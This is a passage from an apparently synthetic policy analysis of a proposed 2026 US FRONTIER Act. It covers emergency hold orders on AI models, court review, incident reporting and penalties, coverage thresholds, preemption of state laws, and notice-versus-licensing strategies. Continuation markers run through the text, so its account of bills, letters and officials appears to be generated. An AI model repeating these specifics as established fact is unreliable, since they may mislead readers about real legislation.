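Northlight could speed this up by requesting a hearing at once. If it got a decision on day 20, the provisional order would lapse on day 27 unless the Secretary had issued a final one. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

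If officials do nothing, the order ends and Heron goes back on sale, so the bill gives the hold the same default as a notice law. By contrast, because the EPA must decide on new chemicals, a backlog keeps them off the market. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic had no expiry date, as far as its published terms show.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for orders also differ from those in older laws. The 1938 drug law let officials refuse a product for lack of information alone, which is not enough for an order under the FRONTIER Act. Under the original chemical law, a company's objection could force officials to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, an objection does not suspend the order, but the Secretary must show in the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

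This standard makes it hard to turn the hold into routine approval. But a developer that does little testing gives the Secretary little evidence of danger. Outside verifiers partly solve this problem for the largest companies. For the others, Congress could add a short, one-time hold that ends once the developer supplies specified test results.

### Closing the other routes

The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground, and courts could not read another statute as authorising such a restriction unless that statute expressly mentioned section 8. A similar rule in a notice law would be more useful than a ban on licensing alone, because the no-licensing clause in the June executive order did not stop Commerce from using export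 law ten days later.

The bill might not have stopped the letter to Anthropic. The clause covers restrictions based "in whole or in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could have given a different reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign intelligence services, or argued that the danger fell short of a catastrophe. Anthropic would have had a clear right to challenge that reasoning in court, but might have lost.

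The scope of the Commerce Secretary's emergency power depends heavily on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of mass harm. Read literally, these definitions require the Secretary to find only that such a risk exists now, even if a disaster is not close. That reading would give Commerce wide power but also close more of the other routes to restricting models. A narrow reading would limit emergency orders but leave other agencies free to restrict models over less urgent dangers.

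A drafter who wanted to block improvised licensing could apply the exclusivity rule to every catastrophic risk, imminent or not. But then nobody else could act if Commerce was slow or mistaken.

The limits on court review are harder to defend. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the order lapse on day 45, there would be no final order to challenge. The government could take a model off the market for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June restriction lasted, without a judge looking at the evidence. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits abuse. But developers may earn back much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months, so even one order could be very expensive.

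If someone sued over a final order, the federal district court in Washington would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could overturn the order as arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force meanwhile unless the judge suspended it. Merger officials must persuade a judge before they can block a deal, and that rule has lasted 50 years. The same rule would be risky for AI because an attack could happen before the judge ruled. A compromise would keep the provisional order in force but let a judge check within days whether adequate evidence supported it.

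### Staff, reporters and publication

A notice law can fail for lack of staff without anyone complaining, because unread filings delay nobody. Under an approval law, companies feel a backlog immediately and lobby for more reviewers, and drug companies agreed to pay for them. The FRONTIER Act is weak on this point because its fees cover only the cost of the yearly register. The July text provides no money for reading incident reports or preparing emergency orders, so both would depend on Congress's annual budget.

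The June draft would also have written the government's testing centre, CAISI, into law. The centre now exists by decision of the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces that provision to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, led an earlier version of that act in 2024. A permanent testing body would let officials learn about models without deciding whether companies may release them, although the same staff could later run an approval system.

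People who report problems need protection too. According to DLA Piper, the June draft contained whistleblower protections. The July bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, so the advocacy group ARI slightly overstates the problem when it says in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report a violation. But the bill does not stop a company from dismissing an employee who reports an incident. This is a serious omission, because the makers of ephedra and home breathing monitors had the evidence in their own files for years while officials saw little of it.

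Companies may also need some protection from penalties. The EPA received more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports after it promised to limit penalties. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who do so promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The FRONTIER Act would instead treat each day a report is late as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. A developer that found an unreported incident from 100 days earlier could face a fine of up to about $100 million if it reported the incident. A lower maximum for companies that come forward voluntarily would probably bring in more reports.

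The bill would give Congress and the president an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting by January 2028, but it does not require anyone to publish the summary. The Secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, while provisional ones would go only to Congress. Outsiders could tell whether notice had turned into approval only if the summary were public and included facts such as when each developer gave notice, whether officials raised concerns and when the model went on sale. The FTC's yearly merger report gives similar figures, so outsiders can tell that officials leave nearly all deals alone.

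### Sunset dates, thresholds and triggers

A sunset date makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. This gives Congress a regular chance to correct mistakes, but it doesn't reliably lead to looser rules. The 1997 law that renewed the FDA's drug fees also exempted many devices from notice, but the 2012 law that renewed its device fees made it easier to move a product into a stricter class. The expiry of the EPA's fee powers brought forward this year's proposals to relax chemical reviews. A sunset therefore mostly helps whoever holds power on the expiry date. Someone who wants to keep a notice law from becoming a licensing regime might put a sunset on the emergency powers but make the reporting duties permanent.

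The FRONTIER Act has no sunset, but it lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending that determine who is covered. The Under Secretary may not lower them, which stops officials from extending the law to small developers without Congress's consent. This limit conflicts with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If smaller models become as dangerous as today's largest, officials will be unable to lower the thresholds to cover them, and the law will look stable while covering a shrinking share of the risk. A better rule might let officials lower a threshold for the duty to report incidents, but not for any requirement that could stop a release.

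Legislators can also set the conditions for escalation in advance. If a model contributes to an attack that kills more than ten people, for example, a law might require developers to get approval for models with similar abilities for the next two years. Companies would then know what to expect, and people who fear a gradual slide into licensing would be reassured. There is little direct historical evidence on such triggers. The nearest precedent is probably the device law, which let the FDA require full approval for surgical mesh without changing the rules for other products.

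A trigger based on reported incidents would give developers another reason not to report, so it should depend on facts that outsiders can observe. Officials also should not be able to postpone the trigger indefinitely, as the FDA could with colour additives. No trigger binds a later Congress, which could still require a licence for every model after a different kind of disaster.

### Overriding state laws

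Companies may accept a stricter federal law if it replaces many state ones, as they did with the 2016 chemical law. Congress has so far refused to give AI companies relief from state laws without federal duties in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

The June 2026 draft had a shorter period, with its limits on state laws about model development expiring after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

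The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer kinds of state law but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still pass laws on child safety, on their own purchases of AI, and on businesses that use models built by others. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the Act would override laws already in force, such as SB 53.

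An emergency shutdown power like the one recommended in California is arguably none of these three things, so it might survive. If it did, Congress would have overridden California's notice duties while leaving a much stronger state power in place. A law meant to prevent licensing would need to directly address powers to stop a model.

The length of preemption affects the chance of escalation. If preemption expired after three years, companies would return to Congress to ask for a renewal, and their opponents could demand stricter rules in exchange. With permanent preemption, the two sides would bargain only once. But if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, there would be a gap, because the July text would not restore the state ones.

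Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defends shared enforcement as a safeguard against a passive federal government. Its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains that under the June draft, state attorneys general could also receive the confidential reports and enforce the law, and compares this approach to the Clean Air Act. The July bill keeps this arrangement, so a state could sue over a late incident report even if the federal government did nothing. But only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order.

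### Three strategies

**One strategy is to keep notice and block licensing.** Dean Ball wants a federal version of the state disclosure laws, and Turner Loesel and the Center for Data Innovation oppose making release depend on permission. This strategy suits a field where competition is fast, tests are unsettled and regulators have few staff. Drafters would specify in the statute what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, forbid officials to add conditions by rule, and close other legal routes to licensing. The risk is that a law with no usable way to hold a release would look useless after a disaster. Congress might then rush through a licensing law, or the president might improvise a licensing regime, as happened in June. Supporters therefore have good reason to accept a narrow emergency power with firm time limits.

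**The law could plan its own escalation.** Demis Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing and make it a condition of release once it had proved effective. This would let officials build tests and hire staff before any release has to wait for them. But opponents of licensing would have strong reason to oppose the first stage, and Hassabis's condition leaves open who decides that the testing works. A published trigger and a vote in Congress before each stage would make the plan fairer to both sides but slower, which is a real drawback if AI continues to advance at the pace of 2026.

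**Licensing from the start.** In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing programme. *Certified Safe* and Geoffrey Hinton also favour approval. The best argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone, so evidence from the first disaster would come too late. Licensing openly is also more honest than enforcing a notice law as if it were a licence, because companies know the rules and can appeal. The main objections are that most dangers have no agreed pass mark and that a new agency might leave companies waiting for years.

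The Senate's draft does not fit clearly into any of these. The bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, Stan reports, citing Reuters. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The bill would require approval if developers had to wait for officials to finish testing before they could launch. Otherwise, it would be notice with a power to hold.

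Legislators must also choose whether to regulate models or the companies that make them. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on entity-based regulation, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law should cover companies that spend heavily on AI research rather than models trained with a certain amount of computing power. Such a law would apply to internal use and frequent updates without a separate decision about each model, and would need fewer changes as training became more efficient. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach, using computing power to decide which developers it covers and company size to decide how much they must do.

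A company-based notice law should therefore stay useful for longer. But if it did escalate, it would probably become a company licence, which officials could suspend for all of the company's models at once. A drafter could reduce that danger by limiting every order to named models. The FRONTIER Act largely does this, although its orders also cover modified versions of the restricted model and new models trained largely on it.

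### The bills in December 2026

None of these federal bills has become law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Hugging Face break-in prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to call in August for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

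The Senate talks stalled at the end of September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to come after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation that month. A bill will still need his signature after Democrats take control of both houses. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
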